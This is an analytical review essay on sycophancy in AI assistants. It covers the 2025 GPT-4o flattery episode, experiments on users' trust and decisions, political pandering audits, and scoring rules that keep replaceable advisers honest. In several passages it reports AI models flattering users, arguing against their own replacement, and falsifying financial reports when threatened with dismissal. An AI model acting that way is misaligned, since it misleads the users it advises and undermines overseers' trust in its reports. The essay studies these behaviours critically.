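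Information about the user had a larger effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of an invented user before a message from that user and compared the answers of 14 models with and without it. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the length of the prompt doesn't explain the result. Nobody rated these answers, so presumably the profile helped the models predict what the user would like to hear, and a tendency from earlier training could then have led them to say it.

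### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, user approval affected both how OpenAI trained a new version of ChatGPT and why the company released it. OpenAI gives its own account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

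The update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, introduced a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Engineers made many candidate versions, chose a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, and compared them in A/B tests, which give different users different versions. According to four employees, users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. By then, the share of users who came back each day or week was an important measure at the company.

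HH also had to pass what OpenAI calls a "vibe check" by the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. The team thought something was off, because HH's replies were too geared towards prolonging conversations and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have supported this impression, and its other tests looked good. It gave those results more weight than the team's impression and released HH on 25 April.

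Users immediately complained about the flattery. One asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI withdrew a version that had done well with users in testing because users complained about it. These may have been different people, since the test recorded the habits of a small sample and the complaints came from ChatGPT's most vocal users. Praise for a soggy cereal café is also easy to recognise as flattery. The version that OpenAI restored, known as GG, flattered users less obviously, but it too was sycophantic by the chief executive's account of the company's recent updates. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing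 improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT that year, three of whom died. Such cases can't show how many of the crises would have happened without an agreeable chatbot. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which validated users less and challenged delusional thinking more.

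Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt that they had lost a friend. After protests, OpenAI restored access to GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that competition was fiercer than ever. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI also let customers choose a friendlier personality. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, again over the objections of devoted users.

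Accounts differ on how far the company meant to encourage flattery. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, blames errors in training and testing, and reports that people who train models' behaviour at the leading companies don't think about retention at all. The Times's account could still be true, because choosing between versions of a model can bring out behaviour that training alone doesn't, as it did in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

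### Competition between assistants

Some developers have aimed for retention from the start. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) argues that engagement is the critical property to optimise in entertainment chatbots, and uses return visits as one sign of success.

Competition may reward things other than quality. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3 per cent rise in sales came with 14 per cent more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9 per cent gain in votes came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, even though the models were told to stay truthful. These models were persuading an audience rather than advising it. In their experiments on AI advice, Conlon and Schwardmann found little evidence that market forces or users' choices make sycophancy more distorting. The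 argument therefore depends heavily on how people choose advisers, which simulated audiences can't establish.

A more extreme possibility is that AI systems spread because they promote themselves. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which software divides each machine's output between goods for people and new machines that run the same software. Each machine must produce one replacement to keep the number of machines steady, and people consume the rest. A small error could then create software that makes slightly more copies of itself than it should.

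If buyers can see exactly how the software behaves, they pay less for machines that make too many copies, so firms use those machines less and the faulty software dies out. But if buyers see only a noisy measure of performance, a small fault hardly affects the price, and the software still gains by copying itself faster. Ely and Szentes show that, as faults get smaller, the market's response shrinks much faster than the reproductive advantage.

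As a rough illustration, suppose that overproducing copies by a fraction *x* adds *x* to the software's growth rate, while lower prices subtract 20*x*². A fault of 10 per cent gains 0.1 and loses 0.2, so it disappears. A fault of 1 per cent gains 0.01 and loses 0.002, so it spreads. Unless buyers' information is perfect, the only stable outcome in the model is that machines make only machines and people consume nothing.

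An assistant that slightly favoured its own continued use might be just as hard for users to detect. But the model does not include users' approval, and it depends on machines passing on their software when they produce new machines. With AI assistants, a company decides which ones to copy and can change its mind.

Boudry and Friederich (2024) make this point in *The Selfish Machine*, in reply to a related argument by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who expects natural selection to give AI systems drives for self-preservation and dominance. They compare the development of AI to the domestication of animals. Because people with foresight choose which systems to develop, even a ruthless market might favour docile and obedient ones. They agree that systems that reproduced without human supervision could be a grave danger.

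This is a good reason to doubt that firms would let consumption fall to zero. It is less reassuring about sycophancy, which isn't selfish and could easily be mistaken for docility. Also, breeders can select only for traits they notice. OpenAI's managers stepped in, but only after releasing HH and receiving complaints from users.

### Advice from models that face replacement

In all these cases, the model can become agreeable without responding to the risk of being dropped. There is little evidence on whether a model changes its advice when it learns that users may stop using it. The closest experiments concern the model's own replacement or the reporting of bad results.

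Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 23 models whether a company should replace an AI system with a slightly better one. Each model faced each scenario twice, once as the existing system and once as the proposed replacement. The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the existing system in the first role but replacing it in the second. Thirteen models did so in more than 40 per cent of scenarios, and the rates ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a version of Grok 4.

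When biased models played the existing system, they cited switching costs and operational risks that they dismissed when they played the replacement. These reversals were most common when the new system was only marginally better, and more reasoning made them less frequent. But a model that simply argues for whichever side it represents would behave in much the same way, so the results don't show that the threat of replacement caused the bias.

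In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) told four models acting as a company's financial manager that consecutive losses would lead to their dismissal. The models reported profits accurately in two good years. In the three loss-making years that followed, they reported false profits in 31 of 60 cases. The threat applied in both good and bad years, so this comparison can't separate its effect from a general reluctance to report bad news. The researchers also told the models that they might not be fully monitored.

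A direct test would keep the question and evidence the same and vary only whether the user threatens to switch to another assistant after an unwelcome answer. Neither study did this. For now, there is much better evidence that approval shapes models through training and selection than that models adjust their advice to avoid being dropped.

### Rules and release tests

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also said it would treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even if A/B tests looked good and the only evidence was testers' judgement. Under that rule, the doubts about HH could have stopped its release. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. But Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot passed such tests, so developers also have to examine the kinds of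 conversation they trained the model on.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward during training whenever the model agrees with a false belief. The penalty would be just large enough to stop agreement from becoming more common than in the original model. In the café example with *w* at 0.6, it would be 0.06, which cancels the high street's lead. Agreement is hard to detect reliably, because a model can endorse a belief by what it leaves out.

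Developers have also put their aims in writing. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, says they should help users rather than flatter them. The spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released HH, and the company concluded that stated goals need to be backed by strong tests. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, also rejects flattery and says that Claude shouldn't encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude only as they would to a trusted friend, because the contact does them good.

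Models from companies with such rules still differ in how much they defer to users. *Pander Score* (2026) measures how far a model's stated belief in a claim moves with the belief the user seems to hold. In August 2026, when users asked questions, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored +1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored +7, and GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai scored +28. When users assigned a task, the scores rose to +19, +18 and +70. Some of that increase may be legitimate, because people who ask for help with work often want it to reflect their own view. But a user who takes the finished work as independent support for that view would be misled.

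## Do users return to agreeable AI advisers, and are their decisions worse for it?

A company profits from an agreeable assistant only if users keep coming back, and users are worse off only if its agreement changes what they think or do. Researchers have tested both effects, but mostly with paid participants and over minutes or weeks.

### Trust and intended return

Myra Cheng and colleagues examined both questions in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (*Science*, March 2026). They first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed something a user had done or was thinking of doing. On ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39 per cent of the time, and the models' rate was 48 percentage points higher on average. The researchers also took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault.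 The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51 per cent of cases. In a third set of messages, users described harmful acts such as deceiving a colleague or faking a signature, and the models endorsed 47 per cent of them.

The study's best-known figure is that AI affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. This appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, so it is best read as percentage points. The figure also depends on which cases the researchers chose. They selected only Reddit posts whose authors people had not endorsed, so the human endorsement rate for those posts was zero.

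Myra Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, people imagined they had written one of the Reddit posts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real quarrel from their past with a chatbot. Some talked to a critical chatbot and others to one that endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

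Among people who discussed a quarrel of their own, those who used the endorsing chatbot rated themselves 25 per cent higher on being in the right than those who used the critical one. They were also 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were roughly two to three times as large among people who only imagined a quarrel. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 per cent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received endorsement.

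Participants nevertheless preferred the endorsing replies, rating them 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. They also trusted the source of these replies more and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would return to it with similar questions. Many described the endorsing chatbot as "objective" or "fair". People who were told that a reply came from an AI instead of a human trusted it less, but it influenced their view of the quarrel just as much.

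Participants said they would return, but that doesn't show that they would. Saying so committed them to nothing, and they were asked straight after the conversation, before they could see how the advice worked out or try another assistant. They may also have been avoiding criticism more than seeking agreement, because the only alternative was a chatbot that expressed disapproval of them. The researchers left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as agreement.

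### Choosing a chatbot to use again

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people briefly discussed a personal problem with three unlabelled chatbots: one that affirmed their views, one that stayed impartial and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6 per cent chose the affirming one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it had understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it had given the most useful advice.

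In a longer experiment, the same team assigned 1,364 people to one of these chatbots or to none. Those with a chatbot talked to it twelve times over three weeks. By the end, people with the affirming chatbot were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than for people with the neutral chatbot. About 84 per cent of chatbot users completed every session, and the drop-out rate didn't differ significantly between versions. But the researchers paid people to attend, so these rates are weak evidence of which chatbot they would have returned to unpaid.

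After each conversation, Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later task. To give the answers a small consequence, they carried out one of these choices for 1 per cent of participants. Participants chose the same chatbot about 65 per cent of the time. Making an already agreeable chatbot much more agreeable lowered that share by 1.5 percentage points, a marginally significant drop, and participants found the conversations slightly less useful and enjoyable. Replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.2 raised the share by 5.6 points.

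These results are compatible if people like some agreement but soon stop wanting more. Ibrahim's team compared an affirming chatbot with a neutral one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared two that both favoured the user's side. The topics also differed, and people may want more reassurance about a failing friendship than about a savings account. On this evidence, a company could lose users by making its assistant neutral about personal problems, but has little to gain by making an agreeable assistant even more agreeable.

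None of these experiments observed whether people chose to come back. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o did, but the flattering version that users returned to more often also differed from the others in ways besides flattery. To isolate the effect of agreement, a company would have to give ordinary users versions that differed only in how readily they agreed, and follow those users long enough to see who left.

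### Choices with and without advice

Conlon and Schwardmann examined decisions more directly. In March 2026 they gave 1,510 Americans ten problems each, drawn from a set of 30 that economists commonly study. The problems included splitting money between savings and shares, forecasting a company's earnings and deciding how much of $3 to give a stranger. For each problem, participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or first talked to a chatbot for about three minutes. The researchers designed one version of the chatbot to resemble ChatGPT and instructed another to help participants feel confident in their leaning.

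Without a conversation, the average gap between participants who leaned opposite ways was 1.03 standard deviations. Talking to the ordinary chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth, even though 62 per cent of the arguments the chatbot raised supported the participant's leaning. With the more sycophantic version, that share rose to 77 per cent and the gap was about the same as with no conversation, so the added agreement did not appear to push people further in the direction they already favoured. Of 249 researchers who answered a survey about the experiment, 82 per cent had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap.

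A narrower gap doesn't always mean better decisions, because people with different tastes may be right to choose differently. Seven of the problems had a correct answer, and on those the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. This is better evidence that the advice helped, although the improvement is modest.

Three of the problems also exaggerate the narrowing, because they allowed only two answers. If nearly everyone who leans towards "yes" would have chosen it anyway, almost any change of mind brings the groups closer. When Conlon and Schwardmann used participants' stated certainty for these problems instead of their choices, the overall reduction fell from 0.21 to 0.13 standard deviations but remained statistically significant.

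### Can users correct for the slant?

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect AI to take their side and allow for it. In their model, two users start with estimates that differ by Δ. An AI has its own evidence and shifts its report by *β* in the direction each user leans. Each user expects a shift of *b*, subtracts it, and gives the result a weight of *w* and her own estimate the rest. The advice changes the gap between them by

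*w* × [2(*β* − *b*) − Δ].

The shared evidence draws the users together, while any shift they didn't expect pushes both of them apart.

Suppose two café owners are considering the same site. One expects it to take £120,000 a year and the other £80,000, so they start £40,000 apart. The AI's evidence points to £100,000, and each owner gives its advice the same weight as their own estimate.

| Shift towards each owner's leaning | Final gap if they expect the shift | Final gap if they expect none |
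|---|---|---|
| £0 | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| £10,000 | £20,000 | £30,000 |
| £20,000 | £20,000 | £40,000 |
| £30,000 | £20,000 | £50,000 |

Owners who expect the shift in the AI's advice end up as close together as if the AI had been impartial. Owners who take the advice at face value also move closer together, unless the shift is at least half their original disagreement. The narrower gap in the experiment therefore doesn't prove that participants discounted the advice, since they may have believed all of it and still learned enough to move closer together.

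People who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less, which is better evidence for discounting because it is what we would see if experience had taught them what to expect. However, the frequent users also found the conversations considerably more useful, so they may have given the advice more weight, which would also narrow the gap.

Discounting also has a drawback if users are unsure how large the shift is. In the model, *w* is the variance of the user's own estimate divided by the sum of that variance, the variance of the AI's evidence and the variance of the shift. If the user's estimate and the AI's evidence have equal variance and the shift is known, *w* is one half. If the shift is as uncertain as the evidence, *w* falls to one third, so the user learns less even though she isn't misled on average. Sophisticated users also learn less in Egorov and Sonin's model,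 though for a different reason.

### Why the findings differ

The experiments on quarrels and on economic choices compared agreeable AI with different alternatives.

| Experiment | Agreeable AI compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Myra Cheng and colleagues | AI that criticised the user | Users more convinced they were right, less willing to repair the quarrel |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, added experiment on conflicts | Neutral AI | No increase in blaming the other person, no loss of perspective-taking |
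| Conlon and Schwardmann, ordinary chatbot | No conversation | Opposed users' choices closer |
| Conlon and Schwardmann, more sycophantic chatbot | No conversation | No significant change |

Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic chatbot left users with opposing views 0.18 standard deviations further apart than their ordinary one did, so they too would have reported harm if they had compared only the two chatbots. An agreeable adviser can be better than no adviser and still be worse than a candid one. The *Science* experiments had no comparison group without a chatbot, so they can't show whether the endorsing chatbot made people surer of themselves or the critical one made them less sure.

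The added experiment by Ibrahim's team, with 1,099 participants, suggests that criticism accounts for part of the difference. The result isn't conclusive, because the team asked how much people blamed the other person, and someone can feel more justified without blaming the other person more. Some participants may also have taken the neutral chatbot's replies as agreement, as Myra Cheng's team found with neutral replies.

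The chatbots also differed in how much they could contribute. A chatbot advising on shares or a tax bill can add facts the user hasn't considered, and Conlon and Schwardmann found more convergence in conversations where it stated more of them. A chatbot advising on a quarrel has only one party's account, so it has little independent evidence that could draw the two parties together, even if both ask it for advice. The endorsing replies in the *Science* study were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

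Moral subject matter alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, because convergence was about as strong in problems with a moral side, such as giving money to a stranger, as in the others. But those problems asked people what to do next, while people in a quarrel are defending something they have already done. Users may find it harder to discount praise for their own conduct than an argument for buying shares, and participants who called an endorsing chatbot "objective" evidently didn't discount its praise much. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more to confirm people's choices when their identity is at stake.

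Agreeable chatbots may also affect users beyond the decisions they make. In the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people with the affirming chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. The difference is small, and the measure was exploratory. The researchers attribute it partly to people comparing the chatbot with their friends and family, since it made them feel almost as well understood. People with the affirming chatbot didn't spend less time with others or become less intellectually humble.

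### Political pandering

Identity is often at stake in politics. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) audited ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. They had another language model play users with five political outlooks, from the populist right to the anti-establishment left, and discuss immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The simulated users didn't state their ideology, but their arguments made it fairly clear. The assistants moved towards the user's initial view in 60 to 90 per cent of conversations, recommended different news sources to different users and sometimes encouraged them to act on their views. Pandering was strongest with the most extreme simulated users.

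The researchers told the simulated users to try to change the assistant's position, so the conversations test how assistants respond to sustained argument. Someone who asks a single question may get a different response. The assistants were also sometimes right to agree. For example, one simulated liberal argued that American elections are overwhelmingly secure, and an assistant that came to agree would not necessarily be pandering. The assistants also expressed different levels of confidence in identical facts depending on who was asking, which is stronger evidence of pandering.

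In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations with six AI systems. Scripted users revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk, asked the same question whatever their identity, and pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT matched every user's view, while Google's Gemma declined to take a position with anyone. Anthropic's Claude refused to answer most users but answered 35 per cent of strongly conservative ones, without adopting their view. Grok accommodated conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems kept the same position regardless of the user's politics.

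All six assistants accommodated the user about whether pineapple belongs on pizza. They can evidently adapt to a user's tastes, so their restraint on political questions comes from how developers built them, not from a lack of ability. A general tendency to seek approval is unlikely to explain Grok's behaviour, since it would lead Grok to accommodate liberals too. An earlier version of Grok did accommodate liberals on abortion, so a developer can change whom an assistant agrees with between releases.

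Both audits used simulated users, so they show what assistants say to users with different politics but not whether real users would change their minds or come back.

### Memory and long conversations

An assistant can learn more about users who keep returning, and this may make it more agreeable. To test this, researchers at MIT and Penn State recruited 38 people to use a chatbot in their daily lives for two weeks, during which they sent about 90 messages each. Their paper, *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain and Park, 2025), compares models' answers with and without this history. It distinguishes *agreement sycophancy*, or affirming the user too readily, from *perspective sycophancy*, or reflecting the user's viewpoint.

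Four of the five models affirmed users more when they had the history. A short user profile, like those assistants store as memory, had the largest effect, raising agreement sycophancy by 45 per cent in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models also became more agreeable after reading invented conversations that contained nothing about the user, so the length of a conversation may matter as well as what it reveals.

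Perspective sycophancy increased only when a model could infer the user's views. *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, an MIT News article by Zewe, reports that participants said the models understood their politics about half the time. A wrong guess could lead an assistant to repeat views the user doesn't hold, which would probably win it little approval.

The sample of 38 people is small, and newer models have replaced those in the study. If the pattern holds, though, the experiments on return and decisions may understate what happens in ordinary use. The conversations in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment lasted at most four minutes, and Ibrahim's team erased the chatbot's memory after every session. A regular user's assistant could become more agreeable the longer she used it. If the change were gradual, she might keep discounting its advice by the same amount when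 she should discount it more.

### What counts as sycophancy

To find out whether their chatbot was typical, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. The messages covered each of the 30 problems twice, with the user leaning a different way each time. Every model gave more arguments for the user's side than against it. About three-quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and none was as sycophantic as the exaggerated version. The researchers found no significant trend in sycophancy since 2024, and their sample included models in use as late as September 2026, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1.

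A strength of this test is that it gives the model users with opposite leanings. If the model favours shares when the user leans towards them and savings when she doesn't, the evidence can't justify both recommendations. But the researchers rated only first replies, and they used the models through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let developers send requests from their own software. Most people use an app or website, where the company may add instructions, memory and filters.

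Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, show that sycophancy can differ greatly between an assistant's website and its API. They gave four assistants the same accounts of quarrels both ways and scored the replies on four kinds of sycophancy, such as softening criticism. On average, they found sycophancy in 82 per cent of ChatGPT's results on the website and 64 per cent through the API. Claude and Gemini were also more sycophantic on their websites, but DeepSeek was less sycophantic on its website. They cite a review of 113 studies of sycophancy, 96 per cent of which relied mainly on APIs.

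Different tests can also rank the same models in opposite orders. Klem and Peters point out that Gemini was the most sycophantic model on a test of agreement with factual claims and the least sycophantic on a test of how far models protect a user's self-image. The second test relies on verdicts from the same Reddit forum that Myra Cheng's team used, and the forum's members may judge quarrels differently from people elsewhere. One part of the second test avoids much of this problem by giving a model each side's account of the same quarrel separately and counting how often the model clears both people of blame. DeepSeek cleared both in 82 per cent of quarrels through the API and 43 per cent on its website.

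Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*. Sycophancy means trying to win someone's approval, but none of the studies they reviewed had asked people whether the replies came across that way. They also argue that some tests can't separate sycophancy from personalisation. If a user says that she is a doctoral student and gets a more technical answer, the assistant may just be matching the answer to her knowledge. They suggest a more neutral term, such as "agreeableness bias", for studies that examine only a model's output. Ibrahim's team has since partly addressed the first objection by asking participants to rate how much their chatbot validated and challenged them.

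The choice of measure affects conclusions about harm as well as prevalence. When Conlon and Schwardmann compared three measures, the share of arguments on the user's side best predicted how far apart opposed users' choices stayed. Agreement was the second-best predictor and flattery the weakest. A developer that removed compliments but did not change which arguments the adviser presented might therefore satisfy users who complain about flattery without much improving their decisions.

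## Which design choices keep a replaceable adviser accurate?

An adviser that stops flattering its user may still agree too often if agreeing keeps it in the job. To change that, the user, or a developer who trains AI assistants, has to change what the adviser must do to keep the job. Each way of doing this has a drawback, and the best combination depends mainly on how soon and how often the right answer becomes known.

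### What to score

A *proper scoring rule* rewards an adviser for giving the probabilities it really believes. The best-known example, the quadratic rule, gives each forecast a score of one minus its squared error. A forecast of 60 per cent scores 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 if the event happens and 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 if it doesn't. An adviser that believes 60 per cent and says so therefore expects

0.6 × 0.84 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.76.

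If the adviser reports 70 per cent instead of the 60 per cent it believes, its expected score is 0.6 × 0.91 + 0.4 × 0.51 = 0.75. In general, misreporting lowers its expected score by the square of the difference between the probability it reports and the one it believes.

A user who simply keeps the adviser with the best forecasting score gives advisers a reason to exaggerate. If two advisers both think an event is 60 per cent likely and say so, they tie, and each has an even chance of keeping the contract. If one of them says 70 per cent instead, it wins whenever the event happens, which is 60 per cent of the time. Its rival then has a reason to say 80 per cent, and they keep raising their forecasts until both claim to be certain.

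Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, prove that no rule that picks a winner without using chance can always make honesty strictly the best policy. They give the example of Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. Landgraf explained afterwards that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the submission most likely to win a prize.

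Exaggerated forecasts can win a contest even if nobody exaggerates on purpose. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an event has a 50 per cent chance of happening. Alice forecasts 50 per cent, Bob 90 and Charlie 10. Alice is right about the odds but can't win, because Bob beats her if the event happens and Charlie beats her if it doesn't. A developer that tests many versions of an assistant on a few questions and releases the top scorer could choose an overconfident version in the same way.

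A fixed cut-off also distorts forecasts. Suppose a café owner asks every week whether takings will beat last year's, and renews the adviser's contract if its average score over 52 weeks is at least 0.80. A strong adviser's evidence makes one answer 80 per cent likely each week, and a weak adviser's makes one answer 60 per cent likely. If they are honest, they average 0.84 and 0.76. But each has the best chance of renewal if it says about 70 per cent every week. An adviser that does so needs 38 correct answers to pass. The strong adviser would need 39 if it said 80 per cent, and the weak one would need 42 if it said 60.

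The alternative is to make the chance of renewal rise linearly with the score. Honest advice, which maximises the adviser's expected score, then also maximises its chance of renewal.

| Renewal rule | What the strong adviser says | Its chance of renewal | What the weak adviser says | Its chance of renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of at least 0.80 | About 70% | 92% | About 70% | 3.5% |
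| Chance equal to the average score | 80% | 84% | 60% | 76% |
| Chance equal to 5 × (average score − 0.70) | 80% | 70% | 60% | 30% |

The cut-off is much better at keeping the right adviser, but it makes the forecasts less useful because both advisers tell the owner "70 per cent". The plain linear rule keeps the forecasts honest but barely favours the better adviser. The steeper version in the last row is a compromise. It would require a retention probability above one when the average score passes 0.90, but the strong adviser does that well in only about 4 per cent of years, so this barely weakens the incentive to be honest. An owner who needs only a yes or a no can use the cut-off, since both advisers still name the likelier answer. An owner who uses the odds to decide how much perishable stock to order has more reason to choose a linear rule.

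Linear rules also require the user to draw lots and abide by the result. She will sometimes have to dismiss an adviser she would rather keep, so she needs a contract or a third party to hold her to the rule.

For a contest between advisers, Witkowski and colleagues propose a lottery called ELF (Event Lotteries Forecasting). With one question and two advisers, each adviser wins with probability

½ + ½ × (its own score − its rival's score).

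If two advisers both believe an event has a 60 per cent chance of happening, and one reports 70 per cent while the other reports 60, the one that exaggerates lowers its chance of winning the lottery from 50 to 49.5 per cent. But the less accurate adviser still wins often. If the event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, an adviser that says 70 per cent beats one that says 50 only 52 per cent of the time. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, for one question and two advisers, no rule that preserves honesty can pick the more accurate adviser more often, under mild conditions.

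With many unrelated questions, the organiser can hold a lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. In the same example, the better forecaster wins the prize about 66 per cent of the time after 100 questions and 90 per cent after 1,000. If both forecasters stayed honest, giving the prize to the one with the better total score would pick the better forecaster 98 per cent of the time after 100 questions, but this winner-take-all prize gives them a reason to misreport their beliefs.

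Frongillo and colleagues show that with *n* forecasters, the lottery needs a number of questions proportional to *n* log *n*. They propose a rule from machine learning in which the chance of selection changes smoothly with total scores, so that no single report matters much. Forecasters may still shade their reports slightly, but a report far from what they believe always lowers their chance of winning. The number of questions then grows only with log *n*, as it would if everyone were honest. For 100 forecasters, that is roughly a hundredth as many questions as the lottery needs, apart from constant factors.

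### What to check

A user can't score a forecast until she knows what happened. She also has to decide whether to look at the advice as well as the result. In Prat's market example, where good forecasters could recognise rises but not falls, seeing both made the forecasts worse. His general result shows that this problem arises only when one answer is a much stronger sign of ability than the other. If good forecasters in the example also recognised at least 75 per cent of falls, they would report honestly even when the user saw both, and she would be better off because she would learn more about them.

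Where the imbalance is large, a firm could have one manager use the advice and another, who sees only the results, decide whether to renew the adviser's contract. The second manager would know less about the adviser, and the arrangement would fail if the two shared their impressions.

Prat also finds that a principal can safely observe more of a decision when its consequences are more likely to become known. Fear of failure deters conformity, so the worst time to look at a decision is before anyone can see how it turned out. He notes that Sweden, which has the oldest freedom of information law, doesn't let citizens obtain information about a public decision until the government has implemented it. He also cites, as possible evidence, a study in which American pension funds earned lower returns on shares than mutual funds did. Pension fund clients typically discuss strategy with the manager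 before investing, while mutual fund clients look mainly at returns. The two kinds of fund differ in many other ways, so this is only suggestive.

The owner may not be able to check everything. If she checks whatever surprises her, she gives the adviser a reason to agree with her. Random checks remove that reason, though in Cheng and Reshidi's model a constant rate of checking still leaves some exaggeration.

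Suppose that renewal is worth £20,000 to the adviser, and that a proper analysis costs it £1,000 and raises its chance of being right from 60 to 80 per cent. The owner promises to dismiss it only if a check finds a mistake. If she checks a share *v* of recommendations, the analysis increases the adviser's expected income by *v* × 0.2 × £20,000 = £4,000*v*, so she has to check at least one recommendation in four to cover the adviser's £1,000 cost. If renewal were worth twice as much, one in eight would be enough. Once the adviser has done the analysis, any chance of a check is enough to make it report what it found, because recommending the option it believes is worse would make dismissal more likely. The café adviser in the basic pandering model needed an 82 per cent chance of verification only because the owner there also thought less of it when it disagreed with her and she didn't check.

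Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, study a similar problem, in which an organisation pays an AI company for text and the company could secretly use a cheaper model than the organisation expects. The organisation can first run a cheap test, such as checking an answer's length, and then decide from the result whether to pay for a thorough evaluation. For an adviser, the first test mustn't be whether the user agrees with the answer, because that would again reward pandering.

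Even selective checks can cost more than they are worth. In one of Saig and colleagues' examples, good work is worth 2 to the customer and costs the provider 1, but a check also costs 1 and the cheap test reveals nothing. The check uses up the surplus from good work, so the customer gains nothing. Checking at random can reduce this cost. In theory, a customer who promises an enormous payment for passing a check hardly ever needs to carry one out. A real user can't do this, because the most she can offer a replaceable adviser is the value of its contract. She may also be tempted to skip the check once she believes the adviser has done the work. Saig and colleagues show that random checks still never hurt the customer, and sometimes help, when she can't commit to a rate of checking or can't pay more after a check than without one.

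The choice of reviewer matters most when the honest answer is "I don't know". Backus and Little (2018), in *I Don't Know*, repeat a story about Daryl Morey's interview at the consulting firm McKinsey. The interviewers told Morey he wasn't certain enough in his opinions. When he said this was because he wasn't certain, they replied that clients paid $500,000 a year and consultants had to be sure.

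In Backus and Little's model, some questions can't be answered by any expert. Suppose that half of all questions are unanswerable and half of all experts are competent. Competent experts know the answer to every answerable question and recognise the unanswerable ones. Incompetent experts can do neither. If everyone is honest, an expert who says "I don't know" has a one in three chance of being competent. An expert who guesses and is right looks fully competent. If the guess is wrong, it shows only that the expert didn't know the answer, which is also true of a competent expert facing an unanswerable question, so their reputation should fall no lower than one in three. Guessing therefore can't hurt an expert's reputation and may improve it. Backus and Little conclude that checking answers against outcomes, however thoroughly, never makes experts admit ignorance.

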